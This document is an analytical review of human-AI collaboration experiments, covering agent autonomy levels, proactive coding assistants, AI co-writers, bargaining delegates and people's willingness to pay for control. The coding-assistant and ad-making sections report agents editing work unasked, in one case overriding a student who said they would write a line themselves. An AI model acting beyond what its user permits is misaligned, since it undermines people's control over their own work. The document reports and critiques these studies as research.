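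The experiment lacks a yoked comparison, in which one player receives the settings that another player chose. Suppose Ana sets her partner to fill the pots in the first round and to deliver in the second. Ben plays in the same kitchen, and his partner has the same settings in the same order, which he can see but can't change. Across many such pairs, the two groups would have partners with identical settings, but only one group would have chosen them.

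Yoking alone is not enough, because Ben may want different settings from Ana. The experimenters would also have to ask all players which settings they wanted, then compare Ana with the yoked players who got what they wanted. If Ana still enjoyed her partner more, that would be evidence that she valued choosing. If these players rated their partners about as highly as Ana did, and only players with unwanted settings gave lower ratings, the benefit of control would come from players getting the behaviour they wanted.

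The existing data may allow a rough version. The fixed partner had eight possible combinations of settings. If each was equally likely, about one in eight of the 116 players, or 14 to 15 people, got a fixed partner with the settings they later chose for themselves. That is too few to detect a difference of one step on the slider with much confidence.

What the experimenters tell Ben could also change the result. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), 21 people considered robots doing household tasks. Their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when it acted autonomously. If Ben learns that a stranger chose his partner's settings, he may dislike the stranger's involvement more than his own lack of choice. The experimenters could test this by telling some yoked players that another player chose the settings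 and others only that the settings were fixed in advance.

Researchers would also need to be careful when asking players what they want, because a player who asks for a partner that fills the pots and immediately gets one may believe that they chose it. One solution is to have all players rank the settings at the start, explain that the ranking won't affect which ones they get, and only then tell some of them that they may choose.

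## Shared workspaces: how much the agent does alone and how much it says

Overcooked players could direct their partner only by choosing its settings before a round. In an office, a document or a code editor, a person and an agent can also talk while they work, so experimenters can vary what the agent says as well as what it does on its own.

### An office agent that asks, suggests or acts

Salikutluk and colleagues (2024) built an office game inspired by Overcooked for *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*. A person and an agent, drawn as a robot behind a counter, unpack delivery boxes together. They shelve books, file green and blue documents in labelled folders and throw away trash. Only the person can pick up documents and only the agent can pick up labels, so neither can file a document alone. Each shelved book or finished folder earns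 the team 5 points, and each piece of trash earns 1. New boxes arrive only if someone answers the doorbell in time. The person can easily miss the doorbell because the screen shows only what their character can see.

Four of the agents have a fixed level of autonomy, on a scale simplified from the older ten-level ones:

| Autonomy | When the agent runs out of work or notices something more urgent | When it would be better for the person to do something else |
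|---|---|---|
| None | Stops, or carries on regardless | Says nothing |
| Low | Asks the person what to do | Asks the person what to do |
| Moderate | Suggests its next action and waits for approval | Suggests the change |
| High | Acts, and informs the person | Suggests the change |

People could command any of these agents at any time. The more autonomous ones might propose an alternative first, but they obeyed if the person insisted, so people had about the same control over all of them.

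A fifth agent, the adaptive one, changes its level to suit the situation. It fetches a label if it is confident about which colour the person needs, and asks if it is unsure. It goes back to sorting books without asking and usually answers the doorbell itself, but may ask the person to answer it if they are closer. Its rules depend on how confident it is, how serious a failure would be, what the person seems to see and intend, whether it or the person is better at the job, and whether the person would have to change what they are doing.

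Fifty people took part, ten with each agent, and each played three eight-minute games. The ratings in the table are on a five-point scale.

| | None | Low | Moderate | High | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average team score | 206 | 197 | 203 | 211 | 220 |
| Commands from the person per game | 30 | 31 | 19 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Messages from the agent per game | 0 | 73 | 38 | 5 | 21 |
| Messages the person answered or accepted | – | 27% | 66% | 16% | 42% |
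| "The agent was helpful" | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| "The agent acted like a member of the team" | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| "The agent is intelligent" | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Teams had the highest average score with the adaptive agent, and Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that they performed best with it, but none of the differences in score was significant. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of 31 to 37 points, so ten people per group are too few to detect a difference of 10 or 15 points. The evidence is clearer that teams accepted more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive agents, which could answer the doorbell without waiting for anyone.

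The ratings are also weaker evidence for the adaptive agent than they seem. People rated it the most intelligent, but the difference was significant only against the agent with no autonomy, and two of the fixed agents scored slightly higher on average for helpfulness. Each person used only one agent, so the researchers asked whether they wanted more or less initiative from it, not which agent they preferred. People with the no-autonomy and low-autonomy agents wanted more initiative. Some with the moderate agent were tired of approving obvious steps such as sorting books. Those with the high-autonomy agent mostly wanted it to make fewer mistakes, because the researchers had deliberately made it misjudge the label colour at times.

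The low-autonomy agent's questions achieved little. It sent a message about every seven seconds, and people ignored almost three-quarters of them. They also gave it as many commands as people gave the agent that never spoke. The questions saved them no effort because they still had to decide what to do next. The interface made this worse, since people steered with the keyboard but had to reach for the mouse to reply. Some were too busy to notice the messages. Spoken questions might have worked better.

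People were mostly happy for the agent to choose its own jobs, provided it chose well, but they particularly disliked suggestions about their own work. All the messages counted for the high-autonomy agent were suggestions of this kind, such as a request to put books on the rack so that the agent could sort them, and people answered only one in six. One participant called such requests inappropriate and "going against my own plans". Even a sensible suggestion could irritate people. When the agent asked one person to answer the doorbell because they were closer, the person replied that they had already been on their way.

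The adaptive agent had an advantage unrelated to switching levels, because the researchers wrote its rules after learning which jobs people wanted an agent to do alone. They learned this from a pilot study in which 36 people played a similar version of the game with the fixed agents. The fixed agents treat every job the same way. A simpler agent that always answers the doorbell and always asks about labels might have done just as well as the adaptive one.

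### Does more autonomy feel more like a team?

In *Is it me or is it us*, Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) had 94 people each work with an agent at three levels of autonomy: none, partial and high. When the agent had partial autonomy rather than none, people felt that they and the agent depended on each other more and had more distinct roles. They also saw the agent more as a team member than a tool, and identified more with the team. Raising autonomy from partial to high made no significant difference to any of these.

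Müller and colleagues describe the relation between autonomy and the sense of being a team as an inverted U that peaks at partial autonomy. But if partial and high autonomy did not differ, a curve that rises and then levels off fits the data equally well. The difference matters to anyone building an agent, because giving it more than partial autonomy would weaken the sense of being a team under the first curve but not the second.

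They also conclude that communication matters more than autonomy for seeing an agent as a team member. They base this on a qualitative analysis, in which factors such as collaboration and human-like cues became more important once the agent had some autonomy. The experiment varied only autonomy, so it can't show how large the effect of communication is. The office study provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Agreement that the agent acted like a team member rose most between no autonomy (3.0) and low autonomy (3.8), where the main change was that the agent began asking questions. However, that increase was not significant, and the people who gave the higher rating ignored most of the questions.

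Someone may regard an agent as a teammate and still want a tool, so a sense of being a team is also different from a preference.

### Programming assistants that speak first

Programmers usually have to ask a chatbot for help, but a proactive assistant offers it unasked, as Microsoft Office's animated paperclip, Clippy, notoriously did. Two experiments tested whether assistants built on language models do better.

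Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students spend 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants. The standard version waits until the programmer has been idle for 5 seconds, then posts up to three suggestions in the chat panel, each as a one-sentence summary that the programmer can expand. The assistant then waits at least 20 seconds before offering more, but responds at once if the programmer runs code that produces an error. A second version adds a button that previews a suggestion's changes to the code and lets the programmer accept or reject them. The third is more persistent, waiting 5 seconds between rounds of suggestions instead of 20 and offering five suggestions instead of three.

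Students passed 18% more test cases with the standard version than with the chatbot, and 90% of them preferred it. The preview-button and persistent versions each brought a gain of about 12%. But 80% of students preferred the preview-button version to the chatbot, while only 47% preferred the persistent version, which students called "distracting" and "annoying".

Students also seemed to get less out of each suggestion when there were more. They opened 9.5 suggestions per task with the persistent version and copied code from them 2.1 times, compared with 6.4 and 3.1 with the standard version. These differences weren't significant, but they suggest that when messages are frequent, people spend more attention checking them and find less they can use.

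The 90% overstates how much people want an assistant to speak first, because the ordinary chatbot had no access to the student's code. One student called it "pretty useless" for lacking context. Students may have preferred the proactive assistant because it had that access, and might have liked a chatbot that could read the code but waited for questions just as well. The standard and persistent versions both had access to the code, but the persistent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the standard version's suggestions. Students may therefore have disliked its suggestions for being worse as well as more frequent.

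*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that, unlike those above, changed the code without permission. Each of 18 computer science students wrote three small programs, each with a different version of the assistant. The first version only responded to requests. The second sent messages and edited the code unprompted, without showing where it was working. The third did the same but had a visible cursor and a bubble showing its intentions, and could attach conversations to particular lines of code. The ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

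| | Responds only | Acts unasked, not visible | Acts unasked, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disrupted | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Was aware of what the AI was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| AI felt like a tool, not a partner | 5.67 | 4.17 | 3.61 |
| Seconds spent taking in each AI response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

Students found both proactive versions much more disruptive than the one that only responded. Pu and colleagues say that the visible cursor and the threads reduced disruption, but the drop from 4.61 to 3.78 was not significant (p = 0.131). Four students also found the AI's visible presence distracting.

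Students took about the same time to finish their programs with every version, just under 17 minutes on average. Pu and colleagues count the shorter time spent on each response as a gain in efficiency, but responses that nobody asked for may simply have been shorter, since many only confirmed that the student had completed a block of code.

The students also felt more like they had a partner when the assistant acted unasked, even though it disrupted them more. One recalled telling the assistant that they would write a line themselves. It wrote the line anyway, and the student compared this to working with a human. In interviews, six of the 18 worried about losing control by relying on the assistant too much, and one described "fighting against the AI". Another was "extremely uncomfortable" with such automation but wanted such an assistant at home.

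Both experiments used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from about 20% in August 2024 to over 90% within eighteen months. Today's assistants would make fewer useless suggestions, which should remove some of the annoyance, but even a correct suggestion interrupts someone who is thinking about something else.

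### When to speak, and about what

Pu and colleagues recorded 398 times when the assistant acted without being asked. Students used 53% of these actions and ignored or failed to notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptive, meaning that students stopped to look, found the action unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it.

The timing of the assistant's actions made a large difference. Students engaged with 73% of the actions that came after they had changed several lines at once, and with 67% of those that came after they had run the program. At these moments they had finished one step and not yet started the next, and after running a program they often wanted to know immediately what had gone wrong. The assistant disrupted students most while they were writing code they had already planned, with 18 disruptions in about 380 interactions. That was roughly three times the rate during debugging, when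 there were 4 in about 265.

Waiting for a pause worked badly in Pu and colleagues' study. Students who stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to try to solve the problem themselves first, whereas the researchers had expected them to have attention to spare. Chen and colleagues' standard assistant also waited for pauses, but most students liked it. One likely reason is that its suggestions stayed collapsed in a side panel and didn't change the code, so a student who was thinking could ignore them. It may therefore be acceptable to offer a note during a pause, even if that is a bad time to edit the code.

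What the assistant said also mattered. Students ignored about half of the actions it took after they completed a block of code. Many of these were messages that acknowledged the work and asked if they needed more help. *ProAgent* (2025) tested an assistant for daily life that uses sensors to judge what its user is doing. Its 20 participants found some rival systems less useful because those systems often asked whether the user needed help instead of giving the information. The low-autonomy office agent had the same fault. Reading an offer of help takes attention, and getting anything from it takes more.

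Students in Chen and colleagues' study most often accepted suggestions for new features and for fixing bugs they had not noticed, accepting 18 of each. They accepted only one explanation of existing code and one pointer to documentation. People may prefer suggestions they can act on, but these counts also depend on how often the assistant offered each kind. Accepting a suggestion also meant adding it to the chat, and students had little reason to do that once they had read an explanation.

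*Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a newer AI tutor that says far less. It watches learners work through problems by hand and messages them when it sees evidence of an error, rather than when they pause. It stayed silent after 96% of its analyses and sent the 40 learners about four unrequested messages each. Those who received messages rated them as supportive rather than interrupting. Of the 12 learners who wanted more messages, 11 had already received some. People may welcome messages about errors, or they may tolerate almost any message if it comes rarely enough. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing this tutor with one that sends equally few messages, but when learners pause.

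No schedule for when an agent speaks will suit everyone. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) is a benchmark for which people in a group chat judged when an AI should have made a particular contribution. They persistently disagreed, so the benchmark counts several moments as correct. In Pu and colleagues' study, three students welcomed the assistant's feedback after a program failed, while two opposed it because they thought it might introduce more errors.

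After reviewing 106 papers, Zhu and colleagues advise designers to make agents respond by default and to keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum. They cite experiments in which people tolerated such interruptions poorly and found an agent less useful when it gave a lot of unrequested guidance. Students did prefer Chen and colleagues' assistant, but because of the chatbot's handicap, that experiment can't show that they would rather have an assistant that speaks first than one that waits.

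### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) describe an experiment from October 2024 that randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements for a think tank as they could, with a chance of winning a $100 prize for good ones. Every ten seconds, the program prompted the agent to decide whether to act. The agent could send a message, rewrite the text, or choose or generate an image, but only its human partner could submit an advertisement.

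The people working with the agent sent 62% more messages. Ju and Aral also report that, as a share of all messages, teams with an AI sent 25% more about the task and human pairs sent more social and emotional ones. In absolute numbers, though, people with an AI partner sent more of both kinds. Ju and Aral estimate that people with a human partner sent about 20 messages each, including about 7 about the task and 12 that were social or emotional. People with an AI partner sent about 33, including roughly 15 about the task and 16 that were social or emotional. They kept making conversation and mainly added instructions and plans, such as asking for an image of a professional-looking person at a desk.

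They also made 62% fewer edits to the text, and the AI did 58% of the writing. In a human pair, each partner's share averages 50% by definition. Ju and Aral call this delegation, but the agent could rewrite the text without being asked, so a person whose partner had already written the headline may never have decided to hand it over. Some of the extra messages may also have been attempts to correct the agent's work. An experiment to measure how much people want to delegate would need an agent that waits until they give it something to do.

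The measure of the AI's share is also rough. Ju and Aral attributed a change to the agent if more than ten characters appeared at once, so they could have counted text that a person pasted in as the agent's.

Participants working with an AI each submitted 50% more advertisements than participants in human pairs, so one person with an AI produced about three-quarters as many as two people together. Raters scored the AI teams' text 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.13 points lower. The AI teams' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them almost five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well there.

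Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the agent added. Part of the gain in output per person may have come from not having to agree on everything with another human. Participants also didn't choose their partner, so the experiment shows how people divide work with an agent that both talks and edits, but not whether they would have chosen to work with one.

### Agents that comment but never edit

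Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, let people decide when an agent should start. They gave 30 people in 14 teams, mostly university staff or students, a shared text editor for a week. Each team could create its own agents, such as a reviewer or a grammar checker. The agents ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini and made suggestions only in comments, and a person decided whether to insert them into the text.

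People could make a request to an agent by tagging it in a comment on the text. They could also write a reusable task and run it by hand or set it to start automatically, for example every five minutes or when everyone had gone offline. Of the 67 tasks they wrote, only 7 had an automatic trigger. In interviews, participants generally preferred to start the agents by hand, and only two imagined giving them more initiative. One disliked the idea of an agent "doing stuff when I was not there". Another said people are always afraid that something in their document will change, although these agents could not change anything.

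Some of this preference may reflect the design of the editor. It showed no progress for automatic tasks, and one person thought nothing had happened until they found the results later. Tasks that ran on the whole document also tended to scatter comments throughout it. Agents added 376 comments while running tasks, and people accepted suggestions from such comments only 16 times, compared with 136 times for suggestions an agent made in reply to someone's comment. But a reply appears beside the text the person has just selected, while a task's comments may appear anywhere. People had started many of those tasks by hand, so automatic triggers can't explain the low acceptance rate. People may mind how much an agent writes, and where, more than who started the task.

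Automatic triggers did suit some moments. One participant had an agent summarise the document whenever everyone was offline, and liked finding out what had changed when they returned. That person's group also chose this trigger so that comments would not interrupt anyone. The summary came between two stretches of work, as did the best-timed actions of Pu and colleagues' assistant.

### Speaking unasked and acting unasked

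An agent's message interrupts a person and takes their attention, while an unrequested edit changes the work itself, and the person may then have to find, understand and perhaps undo it. Most of these experiments either allow only messages or only unrequested edits, or vary both at once.

| Agent | Can speak unasked | Can change the work unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Salikutluk and colleagues: low autonomy | Yes, with questions | No |
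| Salikutluk and colleagues: moderate autonomy | Yes, with suggestions | No, needs approval |
| Salikutluk and colleagues: high autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues: all proactive versions | Yes | No |
| Pu and colleagues: responding version | No | No |
| Pu and colleagues: both proactive versions | Yes | Yes |
| Ju and Aral | Yes | Yes |
| Lehmann and colleagues: automatic tasks | Yes, in comments | No |

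The students in Pu and colleagues' experiment felt far more disrupted by the proactive versions than by the responding one, but the proactive versions both sent messages and edited code unasked, so either or both could have caused the difference. The students' complaints suggest both did. Some objected to messages that came at the wrong time, and one found the work chaotic because they couldn't see which code had changed. The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment, whose assistants could only send messages, mostly liked the standard version. This suggests that the edits caused much of the disruption, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

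Comparing the moderate and high levels in the office game comes closer to isolating the effect of permission, because both agents decide what to do next but only the moderate one has to wait for approval. Removing this requirement also reduced the messages from 38 to 5 per game, so people who objected to approving every book may have wanted the agent to have more freedom, or they may just have wanted fewer messages.

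A cleaner test could use a programming assistant that finds a bug. One version fixes it silently, a second fixes it and leaves a note, and a third only leaves a note describing the fix. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the note, and comparing the last two would show the effect of making the fix.

An agent can't ask for permission without sending a message, so testing whether people want to be asked takes a different comparison. Two assistants could post the same description of a fix at the same moment. The first makes the change only if the programmer clicks "approve", and the second makes it after ten seconds unless the programmer clicks "cancel". Both interrupt equally often and let the programmer prevent the change, so a preference between them would show whether people want an agent to wait for approval or just give them time to cancel.

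## Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

A user who must approve an agent's actions may spoil a good action as well as stop a bad one. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with help from a language model that proposed moves (the adviser), commented on them (the coach) or made them (the delegate). More people preferred the adviser than any other version, but groups earned most when they could use the delegate. Each agent served one player rather than a team, although nobody could earn anything without agreeing to a trade.

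### One trade in numbers

The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Each of the three players starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Chips of any other colour have a private value for each player, between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two separately accept or decline. If both accept, the program picks one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players keep their surplus, which is the increase in the value of their chips.

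Players know each other only by animal names. Suppose a red chip is worth 30 cents to Bear and 80 cents to Bird.

| Bear gives | Bird gives | Bear gains | Bird gains | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 red | 2 green | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| 6 red | 5 green | $0.70 | $2.30 | $3.00 |
| 10 red | 8 green | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |

Both players value green chips equally, so trading them only divides the gain. Each red chip that moves to Bird creates 50 cents, so cautious players who trade two chips at a time leave most of the money unclaimed. Qian and colleagues found that people tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. If a red chip were worth 60 cents to Bear, swapping it for one green chip would lose Bear 10 cents, so players who insisted on even swaps would miss a trade that could benefit both.

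The researchers compare games with different chip values by dividing each group's surplus by the most it could have earned if everyone's values had been public. In the earlier study, groups without AI reached 53.7% of that maximum.

### Three ways to use one model

Zhu and colleagues offered the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three modes:

- The Advisor suggests an offer or a response and explains it. The player can submit the suggestion, change it or ignore it.
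- The Coach waits for the player to draft a move, then comments on it. The player decides whether to revise.
- The Delegate chooses a move and makes it. The player can read its reasons but can't change or veto the move.

Each group played three games, one with each mode. Zhu and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the modes, with 13 to 15 groups playing in each of the six possible sequences. All three players in a game had the same mode available, and on every turn each decided privately whether to use it. The others saw the offer but not whether an AI had helped to make it.

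| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Group surplus compared with no AI, in points of the maximum | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Share of offers made with it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Average joint gain from accepted offers made with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
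| Average joint gain from accepted offers made without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all, which makes "none" slightly more popular than the Delegate.

Zhu and colleagues write that groups significantly increased their surplus only when they had access to the Delegate. That increase is significant in the uncorrected test (p = 0.033), but not after they correct for comparing three modes with the baseline (p = 0.10). The baseline is also a weak point because it comes from the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues say that both studies paid a base of $10 plus a bonus, but Qian and colleagues report a base of $4 and a bonus from one of two games.

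Comparing the modes with each other avoids this problem, since the same groups played with all three. Groups scored 7.8 points higher with the Delegate than with the Advisor. Zhu and colleagues tested each mode only against the baseline, but their comparisons of groups' first, second and third games have standard errors of about 3 points. If the comparison between modes is about as precise, the Delegate's lead over the Advisor is roughly two and a half standard errors, which would make it better supported than the Delegate's lead over groups without AI.

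### Did people's edits spoil good offers?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". The model tends to propose larger trades than people do, averaging 12 to 13 chips compared with about 10. If the model proposes that Bear offer ten red chips for eight green, the Delegate would send that offer. If Bear gets the same proposal from the Advisor and cuts it to six for five, the possible joint gain falls from $5 to $3.

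When players asked the Advisor for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, and about half of these changes made the trade smaller. The Coach had less influence. Only 31% of players revised an offer after reading its comments, and players kept 96% of their decisions to accept or decline.

But the edits were too small to explain the result. Players enlarged 37% of the offers they altered, so the average change was a cut of only 0.58 chips. Even after these edits, the 158 accepted offers made with the Advisor created $3.20 each, close to the $3.29 created by each of the Delegate's 160.

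Offers that players made by themselves, without AI, account for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the Advisor and Delegate modes. In Advisor games, 157 of these offers succeeded and created about $420 in total. In Delegate games, 186 succeeded and created about $578, or $158 more.

The model's offers also look less impressive when rejected offers are included. Players made 729 offers with each mode available. Based on the share made with AI, an estimated 40% of Advisor-assisted offers succeeded, compared with 48% of those players made alone in the same games. Multiplying each rate by the average gain per successful offer gives about $1.30 per offer, with or without the Advisor. In Delegate games, the AI's offers and the players' own both created about $1.50 per offer. People may have turned to the AI on harder turns, but these figures don't show that its offers were better than theirs.

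People also did not hold the model back in any obvious way. When Zhu and colleagues had copies of the model play each other, the copies reached 59.5% of the maximum surplus. Groups of people with access to the Delegate reached about 62%, although they made half their offers without it. The difference could easily be chance, but if people had lowered the surplus, the copies should have done clearly better.

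Time pressure is another possible cause. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than 10 seconds to answer. With the Advisor, players then had to read and judge its suggestion. With the Coach, drafting, waiting and revising took 35 to 40 seconds. A player who used the Delegate had nothing left to do. Zhu and colleagues suggest pausing the clock while the model works, which would show how much of the Delegate's advantage came from saving time.

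### The gain for players who did not delegate

Players who had access to the Delegate but made all their own offers earned 21.8% of their group's maximum, compared with 17.9% for the average player in the earlier study without AI. Zhu and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 21.6%. They argue that the Delegate's generous trades improved the market for everyone, including people who did not use it.

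A gain for players who did not delegate would be reassuring, because a delegate could in principle enrich its user by exploiting the other players. But the evidence is weak. The gain is not quite significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and players chose whether to delegate. Good bargainers may have been more willing to do without help, in which case they would have earned more anyway. Zhu and colleagues make this point, and add that Advisor games had as many accepted AI offers of similar value, yet players who did without the Advisor gained nothing.

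Hiding the AI may also have helped the Delegate's offers succeed, because players who know an offer comes from a machine might be more suspicious of it or bargain harder.

### Being offered help and using it

About a third of players never used the Delegate for an offer. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because the two groups may differ in skill. The usual first step is to estimate the effect of being offered help, called the intent-to-treat effect, by comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not, whether or not they used it. For the Delegate, this effect was 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of the group's maximum for each player (p = 0.067).

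To estimate the effect of actually using the help, Zhu and colleagues divide this figure by the share of people who used it:

$$\text{effect of using it}=\frac{\text{effect of being offered it}}{\text{share who used it}}=\frac{0.028}{0.646}\approx 0.043$$

Suppose 100 people get access to a tax program that saves its users $5 each, and 60 of them use it. The program saves $300 in all, so access saves an average of $3 per person. Dividing $3 by 0.6, the share of people who used the program, gives the $5 saved per user.

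The division works only if people who don't use the help gain nothing from having it available. This assumption is reasonable in the tax example, but in the bargaining game it contradicts the claim that non-users gained. If access had raised everyone's earnings by $3, the formula would still give a gain of $5 per user.

The formula's estimate of 4.3 points does not describe what users gained by delegating. On average, players who used the Delegate earned 20.1% of their group's maximum, 2.2 points above the baseline, while those who made all their own offers were 3.9 points above it. Neither difference is a clean causal estimate either. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's estimate mixes the effect of a player's own delegation with the effect of other players' delegation.

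### Was preferring the Advisor a mistake?

Players had little chance to discover that the Delegate paid better. The instructions deliberately omitted how well the model played. Each player used each mode in only one game, with new chip values every time, and group results varied too much for a single game to be a good guide. If the differences between games follow a bell curve, about 40% of groups would have done better in their Advisor game than in their Delegate game. The difference in pay was also small. Based on the number and value of accepted trades, players earned an average of about $4.60 in Delegate games and $3.90 in Advisor games. Because the bonus was the average of three games, this difference added only about 24 cents to their pay.

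Even a player who knew all this might not have wanted to delegate. The Delegate benefits the group as a whole, but within Delegate games, players who delegated earned slightly less than those who didn't. A selfish player may do best by not delegating while the other two do.

The Advisor also offers everything the Delegate does except speed. A player can submit every suggestion unchanged, but can also reject a bad one. The controllable partner in Overcooked had the same advantage. Someone who cares only about money can therefore prefer the Advisor, as long as reading its suggestions isn't too much trouble.

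Zhu and colleagues favour a different explanation, algorithm aversion, in which people accept an algorithm's help more readily if they can modify the result. They say that players who preferred the Advisor overwhelmingly cited control. But when they sorted the written reasons into categories, the most common reason for choosing the Advisor was that it worked well. Control and trust were the main concern of players who wanted no AI. Many players may have chosen the Advisor because they believed it would earn them more. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were likewise much more willing to hand over a decision when they thought the AI would get it right.

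The 44% and 19% are also only stated preferences. The gap was smaller in the paid games, where players used the Advisor for 55% of their offers and the Delegate for 49%, and used each for just over a quarter of their decisions about other people's offers. Each choice was between one mode and no AI, so these figures don't rank the modes. Still, people who made half their offers through an agent they could not overrule can't have found it very objectionable. To measure a revealed preference between modes, researchers would need a fourth paid game in which each player picks one, ideally after seeing what each mode had earned on average.

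Outside the laboratory, people have more reasons to want the final decision. A negotiator may meet the other side again, and has to answer to an employer for a bad deal. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about everyday and work tasks, and many of them also wanted AI to do much of the work but a person to approve it. Players in an anonymous game have no reputation to protect, so surplus is a reasonable measure of success there, but it is incomplete in most jobs.

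### Paying to decide for oneself

Other experiments have made people pay for control. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), people could bet on answering one quiz question correctly themselves or on a human partner answering another. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had only been maximising their expected earnings, going by their own estimates of the chances.

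In the 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues, participants, mostly students, previewed each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would later answer it correctly. They had a financial incentive to estimate honestly and did not yet know about the bets. Then, with their estimates on the screen, they made ten choices between a bet on themselves and a bet on their partner, each worth $20 if that person answered correctly.

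Suppose a participant thinks she has a 50% chance of answering one question correctly and her partner has a 55% chance of answering another. A winning bet pays $20, so betting on herself is worth $10 on average and betting on her partner is worth $11. If she bets on herself, she gives up $1 of expected earnings. Because she supplied both estimates, overconfidence can't explain the choice.

On average, participants gave up between $0.62 and $1.19, or 8% to 15% of what they could expect to earn from a bet. The two ends of the range come from different ways of estimating each person's limit from only ten choices. By the stricter method, most people paid nothing for control. Of the 69 people whose choices fitted a consistent limit, 18 paid to rely on themselves, 6 paid to rely on their partner, and 45 paid for neither.

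The display also made a difference. Participants who saw their estimates while choosing bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, only 3.6 points more than the estimates implied. A separate group of 22, who saw the questions but gave no estimates, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, the same as in the published paper. People may be less willing to pay for control when they can see the cost.

Uncertainty about the partner might explain part of the premium, since people know their own abilities better than a stranger's. So the researchers gave one group the partner's score on an earlier quiz, the partner's own estimate and the question's past success rate. The average person's premium did not shrink. But across all the choices this group made, the excess of bets on oneself fell to just 0.4 points. A few people who often bet against themselves account for much of that drop.

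The partner in that experiment was a person, but Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found a similar reluctance with algorithms. Fifty participants chose between pairs of shapes, one of which was worth £10. The winning shape followed no pattern, so participants were right half the time on average and could expect £5. On each trial, they could hand the choice to an algorithm after seeing its success rate and fee. For example, a free algorithm that was right 70% of the time had an expected value of £7.

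Delegating the choice was worth more on half the trials, but participants delegated on only 29%. They kept the choice on 47% of the trials where delegating would have earned them more, and delegated on only 5% of those where choosing would have. Participants' estimates of their own accuracy did not explain why they delegated so little, and the researchers report that participants knew they were giving up money.

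Unlike in the bargaining game, people here could see how well the algorithm performed, so ignorance of its results can't explain their reluctance to delegate. But they may have enjoyed guessing. The researchers had told them to look for a rule, and those who delegated could only watch. In the tracking experiments, people gave more dots to a computer when they had a bonus puzzle to work on. Another activity might similarly reduce how much people would give up to choose the shapes themselves.

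Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, propose a more direct way to find that price, by varying how much people earn for ceding control. In a hypothetical example, a person chooses between making a forecast themselves and letting an algorithm make it for an extra 50 cents, then $1, then $1.50. If they first agree at $1.50, keeping the decision is worth between $1 and $1.50 to them, provided they think the algorithm is as accurate as they are. If they think it is less accurate, part of that amount compensates for the errors they expect it to make.

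### How many errors is a human decision worth?

Researchers can also measure what people will trade for control in experiments that don't involve money. In a conjoint experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features. Because the researchers vary the features independently, they can estimate how much each one affects the choices. Brauner (2026) warns in *From Prompts to Preferences* that people may attend to only one or two rows when the options appear as a table.

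Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used this method with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected varied independently of the AI's role and was 10%, 20% or 30%. The other features were an explanation, an appeal to a human, the option of a human evaluation from the start, and an independent bias audit.

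Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% raised the probability that people chose a system by 28.5 percentage points, or 1.425 for each point of error. Involving a human raised it by 27.2. In points of error, human involvement was therefore worth

$$\frac{27.2}{28.5/20}\approx 19$$

So a system in which a human decides and wrongly rejects 29% of qualified applicants should be about as popular as one in which the AI decides alone and wrongly rejects 10%. The same calculation gives the value of the other features.

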